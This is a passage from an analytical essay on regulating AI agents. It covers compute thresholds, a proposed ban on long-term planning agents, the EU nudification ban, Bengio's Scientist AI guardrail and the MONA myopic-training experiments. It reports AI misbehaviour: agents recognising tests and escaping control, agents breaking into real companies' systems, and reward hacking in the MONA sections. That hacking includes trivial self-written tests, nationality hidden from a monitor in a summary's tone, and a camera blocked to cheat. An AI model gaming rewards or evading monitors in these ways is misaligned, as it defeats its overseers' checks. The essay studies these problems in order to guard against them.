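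Such a tax would have many of the same difficulties as a ban. Officials would have to decide which profits came from agents when a company sold the same model with and without agent features. Developers could avoid the tax by moving abroad, unless it applied to sales, as a fuel tax does.

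## Whether a rule can separate tools from agents

Before a government can tax, license or ban AI agents, it needs a legal definition that officials can apply to a particular product. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* cites a computer science paper by Navaie, who wrote that agentic AI had no clear legal definition as of the end of 2025. In its January 2026 framework for agentic AI, Singapore describes agents as having "some degree of independent planning and action taking" over multiple steps, and concedes that there is no consensus on the term. Companies can use such wording as guidance, but a court could hardly base a fine on a phrase as vague as "some degree". The EU's AI Act defines AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both spam filters and unsupervised agents.

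### How a question-answering model becomes an agent

Suppose a small firm asks a language model which of its unpaid bills are most urgent. The model replies with a list, and an employee makes the payments. A programmer can turn the same model into an agent by writing a scaffold that repeats four steps:

1. Send the model a goal ("pay every supplier on time"), a list of commands (read the inbox, check the bank balance, send a payment) and a record of everything done so far.
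2. Ask the model which command should come next.
3. Run that command.
4. Add the result to the record and start again, unless the model replies that the job is finished.

The model still only answers questions, and the programmer has not changed its weights. The scaffold executes the answers, which is the switch that Karnofsky's readers expected in 2012.

Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, writes in *How are AI agents used?* (2026) that an agent's ability to pursue complex goals depends on the underlying model and its memory. Its autonomy depends on how people configure the system. Siri, for example, checks with its user at most steps, whereas the user of a coding agent such as Claude Code can let it take many steps after a single request. The range of things an agent can affect depends on its connections to other software, so ChatGPT cannot open somebody's Google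 Drive until that person gives it access.

In the bill-paying example, the model's developer, the programmer and the firm that supplies the bank password each contribute something. A rule that applies to only one of them may miss what the others add.

### A limit on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to adjust a model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. If the bill-paying model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

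The EU already regulates models by training compute. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The bill-paying model falls just short of 10²⁵ FLOP.

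Adding the scaffold doesn't change this figure, because it involves no training. Even if the programmer also trained the model on a billion tokens of examples of using software, that would add only 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The guidelines normally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as its new developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. Here that is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5,000 times what the programmer's training would add.

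Measuring the computation a finished model uses doesn't solve the problem either, because a thousand customers who each ask one question may use about as much as one agent that takes a thousand steps. Osogami (2025), in *Position*, argues that compute is an inadequate measure for agents that get much of their ability from calculation after training, and would regulate them by the sequences of actions they take on their own. A limit on such sequences would apply to the scaffold directly. It would also leave much current practice unchanged, since Stein cites a survey in which 68% of organisations using agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. But the number of steps is a poor guide to harm, since an agent might rename 5,000 files safely and then empty a bank account in one step.

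Compute limits are still useful for deciding which developers to examine. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An office that small needs a simple way to choose its cases. Its examiners then have to find out what each model can do as an agent, and their powers may be too limited. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a security test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts were questioning the extent of the EU's powers after several such incidents.

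### A ban on long-term planners

In April 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed in *Science* that AI be regulated by its design. They wanted to bar developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, summarises the plan.

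Cohen explained the details that September on the Center for AI Policy's podcast. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and it prefers one plan to another when it expects that plan to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. His central example is a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximize its reward over a long period. A capable enough system could earn the most reward by taking control of the process that delivers it and then preventing people from interfering.

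He wants to ban such systems before anybody builds them because he thinks tests cannot show that they are safe. To learn whether an agent would escape human control, testers would have to give it a real chance to escape, and it might succeed. If they gave it a fake chance, a clever enough agent would recognise the test and behave well until its release. Years of good results from weaker agents would be no evidence of how the first agent to recognise the test would behave after release.

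Current tests also have more ordinary weaknesses. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of agency, deception and six related properties in systems available up to mid-2025, and rated none of them highly on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

A regulator would therefore have to identify a forbidden agent from how its developer planned to make it. Cohen suggests listing the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, then estimating the resources and kind of training that would produce them. He accepts compute as a crude stand-in for capability. Systems below some compute threshold would be exempt, but he leaves this threshold, the most important figure in the proposal, somewhere between 10 to the "20 something" and 10 to the "30 something" FLOP. He would also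 exempt systems of any size that purely imitate people, because he expects a perfect imitator to do only what a person could do.

By these criteria, an inspector would probably approve the bill-paying agent. If the developer trained the model only to imitate human writing, the model is exempt, and the scaffold adds no training to inspect. Yet the definition could cover the finished product if the scaffold chose among plans by their ten-year profit, like the firm's loop of four services. The proposed inspection method can therefore miss agents that people assemble from parts, even when the definition covers them.

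Cohen might accept this gap. He compares a group of human imitators supervising one another to an organisation of humans, which he considers a good thing to build. But he concedes that somebody might retrain an imitator for another objective and bring out abilities it had never shown.

The exemption also covers fewer leading products than it might once have. In 2024, Cohen already classed chatbots as reinforcement learners, though weak ones that got most of their ability from imitating text. Developers have since used much more trial-and-error training, as in DeepSeek's R1. A regulator would have to read the training code to find out what each system was rewarded for and over what period, so companies would have to reveal some of their most valuable secrets. Cohen expects the rule to catch some harmless systems. He doubts that anyone can yet draw a tight boundary, and he doesn't think governments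 can safely wait for one.

### A ban on one use

The EU recently banned one use of AI while allowing the underlying technology. Its rule against "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers systems that create realistic nude or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. The ban followed an international outcry over Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that Grok's users had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors.

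The ban, contained in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is not meant to prevent companies from developing the general ability to generate or alter images. A company may not sell a system intended for the forbidden purpose. It also may not sell a general system that lacks adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get forbidden images from it without significant technical modification. Safeguards might include removing certain pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse requests and filtering its output. Users break the rule only if they use a system for the forbidden purpose. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

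A government could write a rule about unsupervised agents in the same form. The table applies such a rule to the bill-paying example.

| Who must comply | Nudification ban | Equivalent rule for agents | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that intends the use | May not sell a system for it | May not sell a system for acting unsupervised | The programmer, if they sell the scaffold |
| A company that could foresee the use | Needs adequate safeguards | Needs safeguards against customers making its system act unsupervised | Probably the model's developer |
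| A user | May not use a system for that purpose | May not deliberately run a system unsupervised | The firm |

Unlike a limit on compute or training, this rule could apply to everyone who helped make the agent. A court would still have to decide whether writing a scaffold is a "significant technical modification", since a scaffold adds software but leaves the model unchanged.

Safeguards would be much harder to design for agents. A developer can train an image model to refuse requests for nude pictures and lose few legitimate customers. But the model in the example gives the same answer to "what should happen next?" whether it goes to an employee or a scaffold. Training the model never to answer would make it useless as an adviser. The developer could watch for rapid automated requests, but not once a customer had downloaded the model.

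Investigators can also recognise a forbidden image, though they may have to check whether the person shown consented, but a payment by an agent looks just like a payment by an employee. The ban on use does not cover users who generate a forbidden image by accident, whereas accidents are among the main things a regulator would want to prevent with agents.

Under the EU AI Act, a customer that turns an ordinary AI system into a "high-risk" one takes on the legal duties of its provider. The original provider must supply documents and technical help, unless it clearly specified that customers were not to make that change. But the Act assigns high-risk status mostly by field, such as hiring or law enforcement, not by autonomy. Paying a firm's bills is not a listed use, however little supervision the system has.

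The nudification ban is too new to have a record of success. A week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. Belgium had a draft law but no date for the parliamentary vote on it. The ban shows that legislators can write a precise rule against one use of a general technology, though it helped that the harm is easy to describe.

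### What 177,000 agent tools reveal

Regulators could also consider what agents are able to affect. Stein collected 177,436 "agent tools" (unrelated to "tool AI"), which are functions a model can call, such as one that sends an email. Developers published them between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. The tools came in 19,388 packages, and Stein had download figures for 3,854 of those packages.

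He used an AI model to classify the tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. The model also classified them as narrow, like a function that only transfers cryptocurrency, or general-purpose, like control of a web browser. Over the 16 months, tools for acting rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of the downloads of general-purpose packages were of packages that let an agent act.

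These figures measure what developers install, not what agents do. They leave out many of the connections built into chatbots, and Stein cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Software and IT packages account for 90% of downloads, so the results are weak evidence about agents in hospitals or law firms. But the shift towards acting is so large that it probably reflects a real change in how programmers use AI.

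This shift makes rules harder to write because a general-purpose tool has no single use. If the bill-paying scaffold includes a function called "send a payment", a regulator can require a person to approve each call. If the scaffold has a web browser instead, the agent can make the same payment through the bank's website without calling any payment function. The browser could also download an invoice or a virus. Some agent software lets users allow or block narrow tools but relies on them to review risky uses of general ones. Stein expects these reviews to become burdensome as general-purpose tools spread.

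People also find generality harder to judge than action. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning checked samples of the AI's sorting and agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts. Six experts agreed with it only 72% of the time on whether tools were narrow or general-purpose, where random guessing would agree half the time. Officials could probably apply a rule more consistently if it depended on whether a tool acts rather than on how general it is.

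Public lists of tools may also become less informative. The share of new packages showing signs that AI helped create them rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents start building their own tools whenever they need them, regulators will have no published tools to find.

Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions, such as large transfers. If banks ran this check, it would work whether the request came through a payment function or a browser, and nobody would have to define what counts as an agent. It would protect bank customers, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it would give companies little reason to build tools instead of agents.

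### A preference for narrow systems

A government can also steer AI through what it buys. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), Sam Relins and Daniel Birks of the University of Leeds propose a rule for police forces and other public services that depends on a system's generality rather than its agency. They recommend a narrow system wherever one can solve the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available.

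They prefer narrow systems because people can measure how well such systems work. When a face-matching system compares two photographs, its answer is either right or wrong, so developers can calculate its error rate and check whether it is higher for some ethnic groups. A summary of a witness statement has no such standard. It might leave out important evidence without containing any false sentences, and an officer could discover this only by reading the statement, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A system can therefore formally remain a tool, leaving every action to a person, while that person has little real control over the result.

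Under their proposal, the classification must follow "the model, not the wrapper". Any product that uses a general-purpose model counts as general, even if its task appears limited or the model performs just one step in a longer process. The bill-paying model would count as general both before and after the programmer added the scaffold, so a regulator would not need to notice the conversion. But a spelling checker built on the same model would be in the same category as the agent.

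This makes the rule more suitable for purchasing than for a market-wide law. A police force knows what job it wants done and can ask the supplier which model the product uses. A general law with the same classification would apply the rules meant for agents to a very large number of harmless products.

Relins and Birks admit that in many cases no viable narrow system will exist. The training data may be missing, the task may be too new or development may cost too much. In those cases, they would require the public body to document why it needed a general system. They also want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have suitable evaluation methods and evidence for the tasks involved. A police force that followed all their advice would therefore have to do without AI for now wherever no narrow system was available.

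## Whether a system can be capable without goals of its own

Lawmakers would have less need to separate tools from agents if developers could build a highly capable general system with no goals. Yoshua Bengio is trying to design one, Scientist AI, at LawZero in Montreal. It centres on a program that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2012 about whether a machine could do even this without goals.

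### The older idea of an oracle

Researchers use the term "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. Earlier researchers mostly imagined a finished superintelligence and asked how to contain it. But even a well-contained oracle affects the world, because people act on its answers.

In an April 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained how an oracle could acquire dangerous goals. Researchers had assumed they would train an oracle by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good predictions. A system that maximises its future accuracy can gain from changing the world as well as from understanding it. It might lie to get more computing power, or provoke a war that kills everyone, because a world without people is easier to predict. On this account, the dangerous goals would come from the oracle's training method, not from answering questions.

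Scientist AI would learn only to explain data that its developers have already collected, and nothing it caused later could improve its score on those data. Bengio compares it to a climate model, which gives the same forecast even if people will respond foolishly.

### From the 2025 proposal to the 2026 paper

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) originally proposed a system in which a world model would generate theories to explain the data and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Scientists could use the system for research, companies to check the actions of AI agents, and AI researchers to work out how to build a superintelligence safely. To keep its answers from influencing events, people could ask what would happen in an imagined world where the system did not exist.

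Bengio and colleagues also argued that more computing power would make this system safer, because its training has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. They cited experiments in which existing models, by contrast, became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

The 2025 proposal contained no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplies the mathematics for one component, called the Predictor. A sorting step prepares the Predictor's data before training, and a scaffold determines what happens to its answers afterwards.

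### Sorting facts from claims

The sorting step turns each piece of text into one of two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem. Everything else becomes a "communication act", which records that somebody said something, along with the source, place and date. For example, the system would store a sentence from the Flat Earth Society's website as the fact that the society published it in 2025. A greeting like "Hello!" can also be stored as a true statement if the record names the person who said it.

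The aim is to let the system learn from human writing without imitating it. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, including text in which people lie, scheme or plead for their lives. The Predictor would treat the same passages as evidence about the people who wrote them. LawZero expects this to also weaken a common attack on chatbots, the hidden command to ignore earlier instructions, because the Predictor would treat the command only as something that someone wrote.

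Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. The line between facts and claims will sometimes be hard to draw. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "Smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, though it is a conclusion from many studies rather than a single measurement. Somebody must therefore decide which conclusions are settled enough to count as facts. If the sorter filed a company's press release as a measurement, the Predictor would treat the company's claims as certain.

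### Learning what is probably true

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior. Computing it exactly would mean listing every possible account of what causes what, giving shorter accounts more weight at the start, and then increasing the weight of those that explain the data well. A statement's posterior probability is the weighted average of its probability under each account. Nobody can do this calculation in full, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

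Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that has declared its product safe. Suppose the product had a 50% chance of being safe beforehand, and companies say this about 95% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones. The declaration raises the probability only to 54%. If an independent laboratory also reports that the product is safe, and such laboratories say this about 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, the probability rises to 91%. A system that had only learned to imitate company declarations would call nearly every product safe.

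For most topics the data would contain many claims and few established facts, so a network might learn to predict what people say without estimating what is true. To prevent this, training would require the Predictor to assign a probability to a claim itself whenever it has to account for somebody making that claim. A second component, the Explainer, would suggest other statements that might account for the data, such as that the members of a group share a false belief. The Predictor would estimate how likely these statements are, and people could read them as an explanation of the final answer.

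This approach assumes that facts about the world explain human writing more simply than a catalogue of who tends to say what. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but treat it as something to test, for instance by checking whether the Predictor's answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. They also accept that a network might contain knowledge that never appears in its stated explanations. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, though this is true only if training has brought the network close to its target.

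### Training that ignores consequences

While training the Predictor, developers must not use any signal that depends on what its answers cause. For example, they must not reward a version because its answers pleased users, or choose between two saved versions by checking which one's forecasts turned out better after release. They may, however, add the observed results of an answer to the data for the next version.

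The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but its training never favours one consequence over another. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance, and it would give a regulator something fairly definite to look for in a company's training code. One of those colleagues, Michael Cohen, proposed regulating long-term planners according to how developers make them. The group concedes, however, that an outsider would find it difficult to test from a system's behaviour whether it meets their formal version of the rule.

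### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some forecasts change what they predict, so more than one forecast of the same event can be accurate. Suppose a bank has a 0.1% chance of failing this month. If an AI system publishes that figure, nobody reacts and the forecast is right. If it publishes 0.5%, some customers withdraw their money, the chance of failure rises to 0.5%, and this forecast is also right. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the first forecast, and a system with a hidden goal could choose whichever one served that goal.

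The design handles this by treating publication as an action. The scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability that the bank will fail if the system publishes a forecast of 0.1%, and then for 0.5%. When several forecasts would prove accurate if published, the scaffold picks one by a rule that people have written down and can audit, such as choosing the one with the least expected harm.

Bengio and colleagues use a simpler case to show what consequence-invariance adds. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and its chance of moving right equals whatever the system forecasts, between 25% and 75%. A system could steer the marker to position 10 using only accurate forecasts, by forecasting a 75% chance of moving right whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and a 25% chance whenever it was to the right.

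Nothing in the data distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant system must treat the two sides as mirror images. If it forecasts 75% for a move to the right at −5, it must forecast 75% for a move to the left at 5. The plan to reach 10 breaks this rule because it requires pushing right from both positions. But a plan to hold the marker at 0 is already symmetrical, so the rule allows it. Consequence-invariance therefore rules out only some kinds of steering. How much protection it gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse.

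### When the guardrail withholds an answer

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the scaffold releases the answer and the probability if it outputs nothing. It then compares the log-odds of the two, where the log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

In the bank example, the harm is the bank's failure. Its probability is 0.1% if the system publishes no forecast and 0.5% if it publishes the higher forecast. The log-odds rise from about −6.9 to −5.3, an increase of 1.6. The scaffold therefore withholds the higher forecast and returns "noprediction" if the designers set the threshold at 1, but publishes it if they set the threshold at 2. The 0.1% forecast doesn't raise the risk, so the scaffold publishes it under either threshold.

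In a more obvious case from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to small increases in rare harms. But a threshold of 1, which blocks a rise in the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.5%, would allow a rise from 50% to 73%. Designers would probably need a different threshold for each kind of harm, and they'd have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

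Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose a hundred answers each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.1, and that their effects add up. Each answer passes easily on its own, but together they raise the log-odds by 10, enough to raise a 0.1% probability of harm to about 96%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving the whole deployment a risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

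*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This may be true of the Predictor, since the same training is meant to make it both accurate and honest. But the complete system still has to trade safety against usefulness, because a stricter threshold withholds more harmless answers.

### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

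A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no hidden agenda, but real training only approximates the posterior, so the main theorem covers imperfect Predictors. It defines a Predictor as dangerous if using it, even with its guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit over the whole period of use.

According to the theorem, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor at any point in training is at most R × C. If untrained networks with random settings are sorted into groups by how well they fit the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a million, the probability would be at most one in a million.

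The proof is short, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to approve about 100 dangerous replies to each, or about 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of networks would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

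The paper calls this figure illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Real errors often have a common cause. For instance, a network might underestimate the danger in every conversation about loneliness, and that one flaw could produce all 10,000 errors. If 1% of networks had the flaw, R would be at least 1%. An appendix notes that the argument weakens if harmful errors are of a kind that barely affects the training score.

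The case for a small C rests on consequence-invariance. Training never rewards a network for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous networks only by accident. A possible objection is that learning to predict well might produce a planner inside the network, even without any reward for planning. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would either appear in the Explainer's statements or have to keep underestimating harm across many questions. Training penalises those errors, and they expect few networks to make them in a coordinated way.

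This reply is reasonable, but nobody can directly calculate R or C for a real system. Researchers could train many small Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The wider safety argument also holds only if the ideal posterior is safe behind its guardrail and nobody has selected the data to push the posterior towards a harmful result.

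Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the protection covers anything a network with random settings could achieve only by extraordinary luck. This is a strong guarantee if the assumptions are correct, but nobody has yet built the networks it applies to.

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers harm from goals that develop inside the Predictor, but not harm from a person who deliberately misuses an honest Predictor. The guardrail might block that person's requests, but somebody with a copy of the software could remove it. LawZero writes that its method produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint either. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but nothing in its training makes it follow that principle.

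The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. Lu and Bengio describe security tests in which Anthropic told its agents that they were working in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected the machines to the real internet, and the agents broke into three organisations' systems. Given the same false information, a Predictor might have estimated that an attack would harm nobody. Lu and Bengio therefore want other safeguards around the Predictor, including independent checks on which computer an agent is about to affect and whether it has permission.

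The largest omission is agents built on top of the Predictor. Its training may give it no goals, but a programmer can add one with a scaffold. This kind of conversion also makes agents hard to define in law. For steering, Scientist AI would therefore at best supply a safer component for a general system, and governments would still have to decide what people may connect it to.

### Whether good prediction requires choosing what to investigate

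Critics have long worried that an oracle would fall behind because it could not run experiments, and Branwen makes this one of his arguments against tool AI. If accurate prediction depends on deciding what to investigate, limiting a system's agency also limits its capability.

Bengio answers that predicting from existing evidence and choosing new evidence are separate tasks, and that a good predictor helps with both. It can estimate how much an experiment's result should reduce uncertainty, which is called the expected information gain. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% of the time if the second is. That experiment's expected information gain is about 0.53 bits, and 1 bit would settle the question. Another experiment, where those chances are 55% and 45%, would yield only 0.007 bits.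 A scaffold could run the first experiment if the guardrail approved it.

The paper allows the scaffold to search databases and run programs in the same way, but only to improve the answer to the current question. New documents must pass through the sorting step. If a learned component selects the tools, its developers must judge it by how much it improves the Predictor's fit to its training target, not by its other effects.

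This rebuts the claim that a predictor cannot help choose experiments. But the complete system now takes actions to gain information, so it is an agent, though one with an explicit goal, and the theorem does not cover it. The reply also barely addresses efficiency. A scaffold might have to compare thousands of possible experiments, whereas an agent trained by trial and error could already have learned which ones tend to be useful.

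Practical skill raises a similar problem. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that earlier models had wide knowledge but struggled to use a web page until developers trained them further. Bengio replied that Scientist AI could learn such skills from records of what any agent did and what happened next. If so, it may need many records from agents that companies trained in the way he considers dangerous.

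### Turning the Predictor into a capable agent

Bengio now says he put too much emphasis on the system's lack of agency, given that companies want agents. In the April interview, he proposed building an agent by asking the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm. Software could ask this about many possible actions and carry out the best one, which would make it an agent in Karnofsky's sense.

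An agent searching for the best action may also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 100,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass. Bengio proposes using the same network to choose actions and to estimate harm, and training it not to search hard where its harm estimates are uncertain. He believes that similar mathematics can guarantee such an agent's safety, but the July paper leaves agents to future work.

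He doesn't expect the cost to be very different from that of current models, because developers could keep the same kinds of network and most of the same raw data. They would change only how they prepare the data and what they train the network to do. He thinks the result might even be more capable, because its reasoning would have to consist of statements that the Predictor can check one by one.

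Wiblin was sceptical because companies would presumably invest in a method that produced better models. Bengio answered that companies had not yet seen the mathematics and were too busy competing in the short term to try a different method. Both explanations are plausible, and we could only tell which is right by building a working system.

### What LawZero has built

In November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page still described no results from a trained Scientist AI. It listed the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In that experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The finding suggests that models might notice signs that someone is training them,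 but the experiment didn't test LawZero's design.

Bengio plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and to adapt larger existing models. He hopes to show that the models become more honest without becoming less capable. By April he had raised about $35 million from donors and was negotiating with governments for much more. Wiblin says a full-scale model would cost billions and reports that critics worry Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.

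*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that the organisation had about 40 staff in July and that its managers had not settled on a final product. Their immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Anthropic has used its Mythos model to monitor itself, so any hidden goal in the agent could also be present in the monitor. A Predictor trained in a different way and used as the guardrail would be less likely to share the agent's faults.

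A guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing power needed, though Bengio thinks one that specialises in predicting harm could be smaller. He also accepts that adapting an existing model would lose the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch on sorted data. Evidence that the earliest versions available to companies are reliable may therefore have to come from ordinary testing, as it does for the models they are meant to check.

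## Whether short-term training keeps a system useful

Bengio's Predictor would learn from records of the past, and its training would ignore the effects of its answers. Myopic training is a less drastic way to discourage long-term planning. It lets a system act and learn from the results, but rewards it only for immediate or near-term ones.

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action. An ordinary agent learns to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. If γ is 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.1%. If γ is 0, every term except r₀ disappears and the agent is fully myopic.

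### How an agent prepares an exploit

Suppose an agent handles a firm's invoices in two steps. It first writes the rules a program will use to catch false invoices, and a manager scores those rules. It then processes the invoices and earns points for those that pass the check.

| Rules the agent writes | Reward for the rules | Reward for processing | Total if γ = 1 | Total if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
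| Thorough | 10 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Lax | 9 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

The ordinary agent learns to write lax rules because they make the next step easier, even though the manager gives them a lower score. It does this whenever 9 + 10γ is greater than 10 + 6γ, or when γ is above 0.25. The myopic agent compares only the manager's scores, 10 for thorough rules and 9 for lax ones, so it writes thorough rules. In the second step, it still tries to earn as many points as those rules allow.

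Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Myopic training removes the incentive for hacks that need several steps, but it doesn't prevent a hack within one step, such as writing rules that merely look thorough to a busy manager. Another drawback is that a myopic agent will skip any preparation that earns no immediate reward, such as reading the suppliers' contracts.

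### Adding an overseer's foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Google DeepMind that tries to restore useful preparation. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An overseer who expects the contracts to matter later can reward the agent for reading them now. The overseer may be a person, a written scoring rule or another AI model, but the score must not depend on what happened after the action. Otherwise the agent could again earn rewards by arranging later events.

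Farquhar's team proves that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and reward. The current reward includes the overseer's approval score, so the agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

The overseer scores actions only during training. The trained agent can work through a long job without anybody rating its steps, so myopic training does not directly limit how long its tasks can be. Training a chatbot on human ratings is already fairly similar to myopic training, since raters usually judge one reply at a time.

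### What the three experiments found

In the first experiment, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to show improvement.

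After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The overseer missed the trick because its score did not measure test coverage. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. MONA worked because writing easy tests no longer brought the agent any later reward.

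The second experiment used invented loan applications. The same kind of model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3).

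In five runs, the MONA agent scored roughly 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored well above that. The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it stressed how little disposable income she had. The monitor detected almost none of this. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

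The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, took place on a four-by-four grid. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The designers wanted it to push in one box, after which a camera would see the box and end the round. But an agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates for the neural-network version, taken from the original team's published data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA training to an agent that always cheated, the agent stopped cheating.

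In all three experiments, the reward lost by using MONA came from behaviour the designers didn't want. These results are good evidence that the method can prevent a planned exploit. They provide little evidence about how much performance would be lost on a task where the best honest plan would surprise the overseer, because none of the experiments included such a task.

### Plans that the overseer cannot recognise

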